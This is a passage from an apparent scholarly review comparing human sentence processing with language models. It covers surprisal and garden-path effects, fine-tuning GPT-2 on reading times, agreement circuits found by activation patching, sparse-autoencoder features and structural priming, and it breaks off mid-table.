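
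In one of their examples, the favoured structure has a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. The next word has a probability of 0.004 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A reader who weighs both structures gives the word a probability of 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.103, which is a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If each reader instead keeps only one structure, the surprisal is 8 bits for 80% of readers and 1 bit for the other 20%, an average of 6.6 bits. The word's average probability is the same in both cases, but the average surprisal doubles because surprisal is logarithmic, so very low probabilities raise the average sharply.

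Each redraw is another chance to lose the right structure. The theory therefore predicts that a garden-path sentence gets harder the longer the ambiguity lasts, even if the extra words carry no information about the structure. Psycholinguists call this a digging-in effect. Christianson and colleagues similarly found that longer misread phrases led to more mistakes in comprehension answers, but the prediction here concerns reading time at the disambiguating word. This prediction is a useful test of the theory because a reader who keeps every structure shouldn't show the effect unless the extra words are informative. Maina-Kilaas and Levy note that the recurrent networks in Futrell and colleagues' study showed the reverse, with more difficulty after shorter ambiguous stretches.

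They also suggest random loss as a possible reason why language models underpredict garden-path effects. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen's forced condition is strong evidence that random loss can't be the whole reason, at least with the probabilities current networks assign. Random loss affects which structures a reader has left, but not how improbable the word is under the wrong structure, so no reader's surprisal in the example can exceed 8 bits.

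### Training a model on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly to match human reading times on garden-path sentences, rather than choosing a limit and observing its effect. They used a method from *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024).

The method fits the usual regression from surprisal to reading time, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of the predictions. Yoshida and colleagues estimated the milliseconds per bit from words outside the critical part of the sentence, so that the same rate applied to easy and difficult words. In preliminary runs, training still inflated the predicted slowdown on the difficult words by lowering surprisal on the easy ones, which raised the rate, so they added a penalty for changing it.

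They trained the network repeatedly, each time holding back one pair of sentences from each construction for testing. The training sentences never contained the ambiguous verbs or the critical words of the test sentences. This is the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted on the word after the disambiguating word:

| Construction | Before training on reading times | After |
|---|---|---|
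| MV/RR ("The girl fed the lamb remained calm") | 7% | 73% |
| NP/S ("The girl found the lamb remained calm") | 19% | 83% |
| NP/Z ("When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm") | 15% | 73% |

The order of difficulty now matched the human order too. The altered models also better predicted reading times for three collections of ordinary text they had not been trained on.

The altered models were worse at predicting text. On one of those collections, the perplexity of GPT-2 small rose from 53.0 to 80.1, which is about 0.6 bits more surprisal per word. Its accuracy on a test of grammar fell slightly, from 82.1% to 80.3%. Kiegeland and colleagues had found similar declines when they tuned GPT-2 on eye movements from ordinary text. Higher perplexity isn't necessarily a fault in a model of people. If Oh and Linzen are right that models predict text better than readers can, a more human-like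 model should predict it less well.

What the network learned is less clear. A copy trained only on MV/RR sentences also improved on the other two types, with its predicted slowdown rising from 10 to 52 milliseconds for NP/S and from 18 to 49 for NP/Z. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the network learned something general about garden paths. But all three constructions contain a verb, a noun phrase and then another verb, as in "fed the lamb remained". A network could do well by giving the second verb a very low probability unless something earlier, such as "that", "who was" or a comma, signals the right structure. Futrell and colleagues' sentences with "struggled", which people shouldn't misread, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the altered GPT-2 still predicts a large slowdown at "took" in "When the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle", it has learned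 to predict slowdowns from the sequence rather than from the misreading.

### Could any result refute surprisal theory?

If training can make surprisal match any reading times, a match is not evidence that reading difficulty comes from prediction. Yoshida and colleagues tested whether it can, using a difficulty that surprisal theory is not expected to explain. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that readers have to go back further in memory to find "the reporter" in the first phrase. Ordinary GPT-2 predicts the opposite difference at the verb. After the same kind of training, the best model predicted only 22% of the human effect, and most of the models got worse at predicting ordinary reading.

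This is some reassurance that the method can't fit everything, but the comparison isn't quite even. In the garden-path experiments, the predictions could use the surprisal of the two preceding words as well as the current one. Yoshida and colleagues excluded the preceding words in the relative-clause experiment with good reason, since a delayed effect of "the senator" could otherwise be mistaken for difficulty at "attacked", but this gave training less information to use. They also accept that more data might remove the limit.

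They therefore still worry that surprisal theory may be unfalsifiable. In its basic form, the theory claims only that some probability distribution has surprisals that predict reading difficulty. When GPT-2's surprisals fail to predict it, a defender can say that GPT-2 has the wrong distribution. If researchers can train a network however they like, they can probably construct one with the right distribution, and no failure would count against the theory.

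They propose two solutions. The first is to restrict the source of the probabilities, for example by accepting only models trained on ordinary text, perhaps no more than a person encounters. That rule might exclude the altered GPT-2, and the failures of ordinary models would matter again. The second is to require that readers actually hold the competing structures in their heads with the probabilities the theory assigns, so that evidence from the brain could refute the theory. This would also require choosing between surprisal and reanalysis, because a reader who already has the right structure doesn't need to build it.

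The first option seems more practical because it can be applied to existing experiments. It also addresses a problem with tuning on reading times. If people spend 200 milliseconds repairing a sentence, that time is in the training data, and the network can match it only by raising the word's surprisal. The resulting surprisal would then include the repair time. A match with human reading times is therefore about as likely if people reanalyse as if they only predict, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

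Eye-tracking might show whether the altered GPT-2 has learned what people expect or has absorbed the effort of repair into its surprisals. Timkey, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary models predict roughly the right slowdown when readers continue past the disambiguating word, but far too little rereading when they go back. The altered model's predictions should be about right in both cases if it has learned what people expect, but too large for readers who kept going if its surprisals include the effort of repair.

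In their 2026 experiment, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen made a single, known change and got a poor match, which is good evidence that a limit on the number of structures doesn't explain the human slowdown by itself. Yoshida and colleagues got a much better match the same year, refuting the claim that no neural network's surprisal could come close. But they did not examine what had changed inside the network, so the match doesn't support any particular mechanism. Training might have lowered the probability the network gives to words that the wrong structure rules out, and Timkey, Dillon and Linzen locate the problem in those probabilities. It might also have made the network drop the right structure sooner, or only raised its surprisal at the second verb. Comparing the network's internal states at "lamb" before and after training would be a start, because only dropping the right structure sooner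 requires the network to weight the two structures differently before "remained".

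## Inside the network: subject-verb agreement

Researchers still don't know what changed inside GPT-2 when Yoshida and colleagues trained it on reading times. They know more about how networks handle agreement, partly because the task is well defined. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Given "The key to the cabinets", a network has to register that the subject is singular, carry that information to the last word, where it makes its prediction, and favour "is" over "are". An attraction error could begin at any of these steps. Theories of human errors differ in a similar way, with some attributing the errors to the stored number of the subject and others to the search for the subject.

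### Looking, removing and replacing

Attention weights are the easiest thing to inspect. They show how much a head copies from each earlier position, so a researcher can check whether some head at "cabinets" draws mainly on "key". This is the weakest kind of evidence discussed here, because the weights don't show what information the head copied or whether that information affected the verb.

A probe tests what information a state contains. Researchers collect the network's states at the last word of many sentences, label each state with the subject's number (singular or plural), and train a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the subject's number can be recovered from the state. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) mentions two problems with this method. The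 classifier may have learned to work out the number itself, and even if the state already contained the number, the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a component. Researchers set the component's output to zero, or to its average over many sentences, and measure how much worse the network does. But ablating a component can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to agreement. Yao and colleagues excluded part of the first layer from their analysis because ablating it disrupted the model's processing in general.

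Activation patching is more specific. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, describe it as replacing a component's activation with the one from a minimally different input. It involves no training, so it can't learn the answer for itself as a probe might. For agreement, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on "The key to the cabinets" and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".
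2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinets" and save the internal states.
3. Run it on the first phrase again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the preference moves from "is" towards "are".

Here is an invented example with two attention heads. The preference is log₂ [P(is) / P(are)], so a positive number favours "is":

| Input and intervention | P(is) | P(are) | Preference (bits) |
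|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 0.01 | 0.16 | −4 |
| The key to the cabinets, head A set to its average | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1 |
| The key to the cabinets, head A patched from "keys" | 0.03 | 0.06 | −1 |
| The key to the cabinets, head B patched from "keys" | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2 |

Yao and colleagues turn such results into two percentages:

necessity = (original preference − preference after ablation) / original preference

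sufficiency = (original preference − preference after patching) / (original preference − preference with the other subject)

Head A has a necessity of (2 − 1)/2 = 50% and a sufficiency of (2 + 1)/(2 + 4) = 50%, so patching it has half the effect of changing the noun itself. Patching head B has no effect on the verb, even though the head might attend strongly to "key" and a probe might decode the subject's number from its output.

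Patching reveals only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. Here, only the subject's number differs, so the example shows how "key" influences the verb but not how "cabinets" does.

### Two units for number

The first detailed account of agreement inside a language model was a 2019 study of an LSTM by Lakretz and others, summarised in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). The network's running summary of the text consisted of 1,300 units, each holding a number that changed from word to word. The researchers removed one unit at a time and tested the network on sentences like "The boy near the car smiles".

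Two units mattered only when the verb was far from its subject. Removing one reduced accuracy towards chance for singular subjects, and removing the other did so for plural ones. When the verb was close, the network could rely on other units, which tracked whether the most recent noun or verb was singular or plural.

The two long-range units were much better protected. An LSTM's gates control how much new information enters a unit and how much of the old value stays. In these units, the gates let in the number of "boy" and then kept out the number of "car" until the verb. Other units tracked the structure of the sentence. The activity of one matched the stretch from the main subject to its verb, which could control when the number units stored and released a number.

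Lakretz and colleagues then studied 20 Italian LSTMs, 19 of which they had trained from different random starting points. They tested plural subjects followed by singular attractors. Average accuracy fell to about chance when they removed the two most important units, and to about 10% when they removed more. At that point the networks chose the singular verb about 90% of the time, which suggests that singular was their default and that the long-range units mainly stored plurals.

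This resembles Wagers and colleagues' assumption that people store plural as an active feature and singular as its absence. But the default may come from the language's verb forms rather than from how memory works. English models are biased towards plural verbs, as Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2. An English plural verb like "smile" has no ending and doubles as the infinitive, so that form appears much more often in training text than the singular.

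### Which verb should fail

If only a couple of units can carry grammatical number over a distance, a network should have trouble carrying two numbers at once. For example, in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…", the long-range units should hold the number of "son" until "avoids". No units are then left that can reliably hold the number of "girl" until "loves". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb, "loves", even though it is closer to its subject than "avoids" is to its own.

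Their experiment varied whether one subject-verb pair came after the other or inside it, and whether a phrase like "next to the fathers" separated the inner subject from its verb. They tested the network on 4,096 sentences of each type by comparing the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. They also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who saw the sentences one word at a time, two per second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. Each student saw 540 sentences, of which 180 contained a verb with the wrong number, and missing one of these counted as an error.

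The table describes errors on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. The examples are translations and show only the singular versions:

| Type of sentence | Example | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other, short | The son says that the boy loves… | almost no errors | few errors |
| One after the other, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows… | almost no errors | few errors |
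| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids… | many errors, but better than chance | more errors |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids… | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

The researchers predicted that a mismatch between the subjects would cause people to make more errors on the inner verb than on the main verb, and it did in both kinds of nested sentence. They also predicted that the mismatch would have a larger effect on the inner verb when a phrase separated it from its subject. People did make more errors in these longer sentences, but the increase in the mismatch's effect was not statistically significant. Futrell and Mahowald cite Lakretz and colleagues' work as a case where predictions from a network were correct, but this experiment clearly confirmed only one of the two.

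The network did worse than chance on the longest sentences because it usually gave the inner verb the number of the main subject. People did a little better than chance (p = 0.028). Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this may be a difference of degree, with the network able to keep track of one subject's number over a distance and people able to keep track of two but not three. This would be hard to test, because people can barely understand sentences with three such dependencies.

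The confirmed prediction is evidence against distance alone causing errors, because the main verb was always further from its subject than the inner verb was from its own. But it doesn't favour the network's mechanism over cue-based retrieval. Lakretz and colleagues point out that an existing simulation of cue-based retrieval already predicts more processing time at the inner verb, partly because the reader needs an extra retrieval there. The second prediction depended more on the network having so few number units, so its failure is a reason to doubt that people have the same bottleneck.

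Transformers made a similar error. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences of this kind. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". With "near the cabinets" added after "man", all four models chose "hold" instead of "holds" more than half the time. This happened only when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns.

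GPT-2 is an old model, and larger ones may not fail this way. The failure is still informative because GPT-2 doesn't have an LSTM's storage problem. A transformer keeps a separate state for every word, so "keys" and "man" don't have to be stored in the same two units. Interference from the two plural nouns is a more plausible cause. If so, the two kinds of network make the same mistake for different reasons, and the same mistake in people could have yet another cause.

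### Does every construction use the same mechanism?

Finlayson and colleagues used patching to test whether transformers handle agreement the same way across constructions. They ran GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet on 300 sentence beginnings for each of six constructions. For each neuron, they substituted the value it would have had if the subject's number were different and measured how the verb probabilities changed.

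GPT-2 and Transformer-XL showed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, as in "The athlete confuses", the influence of the most important neurons grew towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the influence peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell almost to zero. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two agreement mechanisms. XLNet showed only one pattern, perhaps because its training involved predicting words in many different orders.

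However, a single mechanism for working out agreement could produce both patterns. A transformer predicts "confuses" at the position of "athlete", so the subject's number is already where the network needs it. When a word comes between the subject and the verb, the network has to copy the number to a later position. The patterns could differ because the network skips this copying step when the verb immediately follows the subject.

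The important neurons overlapped across constructions. In one upper layer of the medium-sized GPT-2, the constructions whose important neurons overlapped most were roughly those a linguist would group together, but the researchers chose that layer because it fitted the linguistic grouping best. XLNet's neurons overlapped less, which is surprising because XLNet seemed to have a single mechanism.

The study provides little evidence about how grammatical number information moves between positions. Finlayson and colleagues also patched GPT-2's attention heads, but the results were too inconsistent to interpret. They recommended studying groups of components and examining cases where the model chooses the wrong verb.

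### Smaller circuits

Later studies looked for circuits, sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the internal states into interpretable features, and traced how these features affect one another and the choice of verb. According to Yao and colleagues, the agreement circuits they found in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B had fewer than 250 parts.

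Patching every component separately takes a lot of computation, because even a small model has hundreds of thousands of them. *RelP* (2025) introduced a faster method that estimates each component's effect, and used it to find feature circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M. Yao and colleagues used the same method to choose promising neurons, then confirmed their importance by ablation and patching.

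They studied one Pythia model with a billion parameters and ten smaller ones trained from different random starting points. Their main test used pairs like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". In the larger model, they reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for its number, the head carries the signal to the last word, and eight more neurons there adjust the probabilities of the verbs. Some of these eight make the correct verb less likely.

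The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The head alone scores 67% and 68% on these measures, and nearly all of its effect depends on one of the 256 directions in its output. The circuit isn't necessarily the whole mechanism. The researchers added some neurons by hand and removed others, and they say that a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number.

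The circuit works about as well on relative clauses and on sentences from Wikipedia. Its necessity is lowest, at 67%, in sentences without an attractor, where the verb directly follows its subject. This is consistent with a network having less copying to do there.

Yao and colleagues also followed the models through training. The larger one got 99% of the sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 95% at the end, step 143,000. Over the same period, its circuit shrank and a different head came to carry grammatical number. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at both points. Testing only the models' choice of verb would not have revealed these internal changes.

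In Marr's terms, the implementation may have changed more than the algorithm, since both the early heads and the later one carry the subject's number to the last word. Tigges and colleagues, whose study Yao and colleagues review, similarly concluded that the components in Pythia models changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with other parts of grammar in seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it identified the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each kind of agreement shared 15% to 23% of its units with other kinds, such as the agreement between "these" and "books", but only 6% to 8% with phenomena that don't involve agreement.

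Removing the units linked to a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The effect varied widely across models, from 21 points in Gemma to less than one in DeepSeek. The researchers measured activity at the end of each sentence, after the model had processed the verb, so some of the units may respond to agreement errors rather than help predict the right verb.

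These studies identify much smaller parts of the network than the 2021 work did, and show that some of these parts carry number between words. They mostly explain how models produce correct agreement. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that the larger model's remaining errors all involved a noun of the opposite number, and suggest that these might be attraction errors. But the inputs they patched differed only in the number of the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how the other noun leads to errors.

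Their circuit also fails when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences about slogans and posters also have an adverb before the verb, and all eleven of their models showed attraction in those sentences. This is the best-documented attraction effect, and the circuit may not explain it, even though it is the best-described circuit for agreement.

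### Attention as memory retrieval

Other researchers start from the human theory and look for its counterpart in the network. In 2021, Ryu and Lewis proposed that attention in a transformer corresponds to memory retrieval in a reader. Turk and Neu explain that, under this proposal, attention from the verb to a noun indicates how strongly the model treats that noun as the subject. Attraction should therefore increase with attention to the attractor relative to the real subject.

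Ryu and Lewis measured the competition between nouns by the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here, p is the share of attention that each word receives. Suppose that only two nouns receive any attention from the verb in "The key to the cabinets are rusty":

| Attention to "key" | Attention to "cabinets" | Entropy (bits) |
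|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

If a plural attractor changes the attention pattern from the first row to the second, entropy rises, which would suggest that the two nouns are competing. But the first and last rows have the same entropy, even though the verb in the last row attends mainly to the wrong noun. The share of attention on the subject, which Timkey and Linzen used for their single-head network, differs between those two rows.

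Turk and Neu measured entropy in versions of BERT for English, German, Russian and Turkish. For each language, they chose the layer in which the real subject was most often among the five words the verb attended to most. Even in that layer, the subject was among the five only 48% of the time in German and 69% in Russian, with English and Turkish in between. They then averaged over all the heads in the layer, which could easily hide a single head that specialises in finding subjects.

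The entropy results were weak. In ungrammatical English sentences, changing "the statue in the elves' garden" to "the statue in the elves' gardens" raised entropy by 0.095, while changing "the elf's gardens" to "the elves' gardens" raised it by only 0.002. This difference matches the human pattern and the surprisal results. In the other three languages, plural attractors changed entropy by less than 0.03, and the estimates were too uncertain to show a clear effect. Turk and Neu conclude that surprisal gives a clearer signal than entropy.

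Their surprisals came from GPT-style models, so the attention they measured in BERT could not have produced them. A practical reason for using BERT is that its input includes the verb, which can supply cues for a search, as in cue-based retrieval. When GPT-2 predicts the verb, the verb is not yet in the input and cannot supply cues. But BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, which a reader at the verb has not yet reached.

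Even attention weights from the right model would not show what caused an error. A head's output depends on both its attention weights and the information it copies. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "key" and 40% to "cabinets". If it copies whether each noun is singular or plural, "cabinets" might raise the probability of "are". If it copies only the nouns' meanings, the same weights might have no effect on the verb's number. Later layers could also cancel the head's effect. Patching the head would show whether it changes the model's choice of verb.

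### Is it cue-based retrieval?

Transformers perform a kind of retrieval. In Yao and colleagues' model, an attention head copies the subject's number from an earlier position to the position where the network uses it, and patching shows that this affects the verb. For attraction errors to count as failures of cue-based retrieval, the head would also have to copy from the attractor because the attractor's features partly match the head's query.

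In "The key to the cabinets", the attractor could influence the verb without any search, because the network predicts the verb at "cabinets", where its state already contains the information that this word is plural. The rival theory of faulty storage also has limited application in this example, since later words can't change a GPT-style model's state at "key".

Von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences help narrow this down. In "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", the network predicts the verb at the adverb, which has no grammatical number. The plural attractor, "posters", still made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less surprising. Only attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so some attention head must have copied information from "posters". It may have done so because "posters" resembled a subject, as the retrieval theory holds, or just because it was the most recent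 noun.

Number also plays a different role in the two accounts. In the human theory, plural is one of the search cues, so a reader who sees "were" retrieves "posters" more often than "poster". In a GPT-style model, number may only be part of the information the head retrieves. The head could then attend equally to "poster" and "posters" and still produce attraction, because it would copy singular from one and plural from the other.

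The evidence so far shows a model retrieving the subject's number, but only a resemblance to the cue-based theory of human errors. Patching could test the theory more directly. Researchers could run a model on "The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly" and "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", then swap either a head's attention weights or the information it copies between the two runs, leaving the other unchanged. If swapping the weights reproduces the attraction, the attractor's number affects the search, as it does in the human theory. If only swapping the copied information reproduces it, the model makes the same error as humans through a different mechanism.

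## Inside the network: garden-path sentences

To choose between "is" and "are", a network only has to keep track of the subject's number until the verb. A garden-path sentence is more demanding because it initially allows two structures. Surprisal at "ran" in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" doesn't show whether the network represented both structures at "deer", or what happened to the wrong one afterwards. Two studies have looked for the answers in networks' internal states.

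### Splitting a state into features

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, mention one that responds to sentences about the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. They therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of many features, with few of them active at once:

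f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the state, f is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the state rebuilt from them. The W and b terms are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training rewards an accurate copy of x and penalises active features, so most entries in f are zero for any given word. Each feature then tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as nouns that are grammatical objects. Researchers identify it by reading the passages where the feature is most active.

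Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which already had public autoencoders with 32,768 and 16,384 features per component. They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 for each of the three standard constructions, and cut them off before the disambiguating word. Each one had two unambiguous versions:

- After the politician signed the bill… (ambiguous)
- After the politician rejected the bill… ("rejected" needs an object)
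- After the politician arrived the bill… ("arrived" cannot take one)

If the next token is a comma, "the bill" is the object of the verb, and if it is "was", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. The difference between the two probabilities therefore roughly measures which reading the model favours. Both models favoured the misreading for the ambiguous version, but the correct reading for NP/S sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where a full stop replaced the comma. Hanna and Mueller dropped the MV/RR sentences from the main analysis because neither token was probable enough.

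They then looked for the features behind these preferences. Setting each feature to zero in turn would take too long, so they estimated how much this would change the preference:

effect ≈ activation × slope

The slope is how fast the preference changes with the feature's activation, averaged over several values between zero and the actual activation. In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S. The researchers interpreted all of these by hand.

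### What the features respond to

Many features in Pythia's upper layers track syntax. Some respond to subjects, some to objects and some to places where a subordinate clause could end. Their effects mostly make linguistic sense, since object features raise the probability of a comma and subject features raise the probability of "was".

Most of the features in the lower layers respond to a single word. One responds to "the" and influenced the prediction, even though "the" occurs in both readings and so shouldn't favour either. Hanna and Mueller found no interpretable pattern in others. The model therefore combines syntactic information with cues that aren't obviously related to the sentence's structure.

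To test whether the syntactic features affect Pythia's preference, Hanna and Mueller set them by hand. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off. They also turned the clause-end features up at "signed" and off at "bill", as if the clause had ended at the verb. Pythia's preference switched from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The same intervention worked on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type from Huang and colleagues' benchmark, so the result doesn't depend on the 24 sentences used to find the features.

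The result for Gemma is less clear. In the NP/S sentences, the intervention reduced the probability of "was" to one in a billion but raised the probability of a full stop only to 0.4%. Nearly all the probability must have gone to other tokens, so the intervention may have disrupted the correct reading without producing the misreading.

The selected features also don't account for the whole preference. Hanna and Mueller measured this by keeping the selected features, removing nearly all the others and calculating

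faithfulness = (preference with selected features − preference with none) / (preference of full model − preference with none)

A perfect score is 1. Pythia scored 3.48 for NP/Z and 0.20 for NP/S, and Gemma scored 0.23 and 0.07. The 3.48 means the selected features exaggerate the preference, probably because other important features counteract them. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to interpret by hand. The study therefore identifies features that do influence the prediction, but not the complete mechanism.

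### Both readings at once

In Pythia, more than half of the features for each reading of the ambiguous sentences were active, with an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both readings at once, as parallel theories propose that people do.

They also trained a probe on newspaper sentences with hand-annotated structures, and it gave both readings a moderate probability. But it also gave some probability to impossible readings of the unambiguous sentences, so this is weak evidence that the model represents both readings. The object features need a similar check on unambiguous sentences. If they are just as active at "bill" in "After the politician arrived the bill", where "arrived" can't take an object, they may only reflect that nouns after verbs are often objects.

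Even if the model keeps both readings, that may not be why "ran" is less surprising to it than to people. When Timkey, Dillon and Linzen removed the correct reading from a different kind of network, the predicted slowdown was still far smaller than people's.

### Answering questions with other features

Finally, Hanna and Mueller asked what happens after the disambiguating word. They distinguished two possibilities. In repair, the model reuses the features it computed for each reading to settle on the right one. In reanalysis, it works out the structure again without those features.

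They tested this with questions about complete sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the answer to "Did the boy smile?" is yes and the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Pythia scored 50%, mostly by giving the same answer every time. Gemma scored 83.3% on NP/S sentences and 70.9% on NP/Z, so they examined only Gemma.

The features that influenced Gemma's answers were almost entirely different from those that influenced its next-word predictions. The overlap, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set, was 0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z. The most influential features for the answers were unrelated to either reading. Many favoured "Yes" or "No", including some that respond to phrases like "Of course". Removing the ten features that most favoured one reading changed Gemma's score by at most five questions out of 48.

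Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs its earlier analysis nor builds a new one when it answers. The evidence against repair is stronger because they tested the earlier features directly. The evidence against reanalysis is that they found no new syntactic features, but their method could easily miss some. Comparing "Yes" with "No" tends to pick out features that favour one of those words, and syntactic features with small individual effects would fall below the threshold. Hanna and Mueller accept that such features may exist.

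The autoencoders may also miss part of the structure. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that standard ones compute the features at each position without using the features at earlier positions, but sentence structure consists of relations between words. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B with sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "the old" are people and "man" is a verb. When they grouped the words by the similarity of their standard features, the grouping followed the misleading reading. They then built an autoencoder that separates what earlier states predict about the current one from what is new, and grouping the words by the predictable part gave the correct structure. This suggests that the model's states contain structural information that standard features obscure, although the grouping doesn't show that the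 model uses it.

### When a misreading affects the next sentence

Besides comprehension questions, researchers can use structural priming, people's tendency to reuse sentence structures they have recently encountered, to test whether a misreading persists. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, had people read a garden-path sentence or the same sentence with a comma, and then complete a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". In the first of three experiments, people gave the fragment's verb an object in 33.6% of completions after the garden-path sentence and 29.1% after the version with a comma. In both versions of the sentence they read, the verb has no object, so the difference suggests that the misreading was still active.

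Ding adapted this experiment for 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, 22 of which took part in every priming test. The main set contained 93 garden-path sentences and their controls. Ding followed each one with 78 to 92 different second sentences that shared no content words with it, so repeated words could not cause the priming. There were two measures:

- Object preference compares the probabilities of "While the nurse washed the baby," and "While the nurse washed, the baby". The words are the same, but the first string makes "the baby" the object.
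- The surprisal of "cried" in "While the nurse washed the baby cried" is higher if the model had treated "the baby" as the object.

The first measure is closer to how people produce sentences, and the second to how they understand them.

### Removing the effects of the comma and the verb

Comparing the garden-path sentence only with its comma version would be misleading. A model that has just seen a sentence without a comma may leave out the next comma too, which would raise the object preference without any misreading. Ding therefore used four versions of the first sentence. The object preferences in this table are invented:

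| First sentence | Object preference afterwards (bits) |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 3.0 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 1.8 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | 1.0 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.7 |

The effect of the misreading is

(hunted without comma − slept without comma) − (hunted with comma − slept with comma)

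= (3.0 − 1.8) − (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.9 bits

The preference differs by 2.0 bits between the two "hunted" sentences. But leaving out the comma raises the preference by 1.1 bits even with "slept", which can't take an object, so that much of the difference has nothing to do with a misreading. Subtracting it leaves 0.9 bits.

Ding compared the size of the effect with that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object: "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". If the preference after this sentence is 3.3 bits, the same calculation gives (3.3 − 1.8) − (1.0 − 0.7) = 1.2. The misreading's effect, 0.9, is then 75% of the effect of a real object.

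The actual results were close to this. The average effect was 0.72 nats (about 1.0 bit), which roughly doubles the odds of an object. This was 76% of the effect of a real object. The effect was positive in all 22 models and reliable in all but Pythia-160M. On 48 new sets of sentences, it was again positive in all 22 models but smaller, with a median of 0.5 bits. When 12 of the models wrote their own completions, the misreading raised the share of completions with an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

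A model might still have learned only that this writer omits commas after verbs that can take objects. Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" cannot be an object. If the comma habit were the whole explanation, this sentence should have the same effect as the one with "the deer". Instead, about two thirds of the effect depended on the noun phrase being a possible object.

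Another possibility is that the words "hunted the deer" produce the effect by themselves, whatever the structure of the sentence. "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the same words, but the deer cannot be the object of "hunted". The median effect of this sentence was only 12% of the garden-path effect, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over 50% in two Qwen models, so the word sequence may explain a good part of the result in some strong models.

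### Where later text finds the misreading

The misreading could carry over into the second sentence from the states at "the deer" or from those at "ran into the woods". The states at "the deer" come before "ran" and are identical to those in the sentence where the deer really is the object, because the preceding words are the same. The states at "ran into the woods" could reflect the correct structure, the misreading or both.

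Ding used activation patching to find out which states matter. The replacement states for "the deer" came from the comma version, in which the network had processed the deer as a subject. Ding also recomputed the states at "ran into the woods" with these replacements in place. The second sentence then had access to the new states in only one of the two places and the original states everywhere else. This is the share of the effect on object preference that remained, for five of the nine models tested and for the average:

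| Model | After replacing "the deer" | After replacing "ran into the woods" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% |
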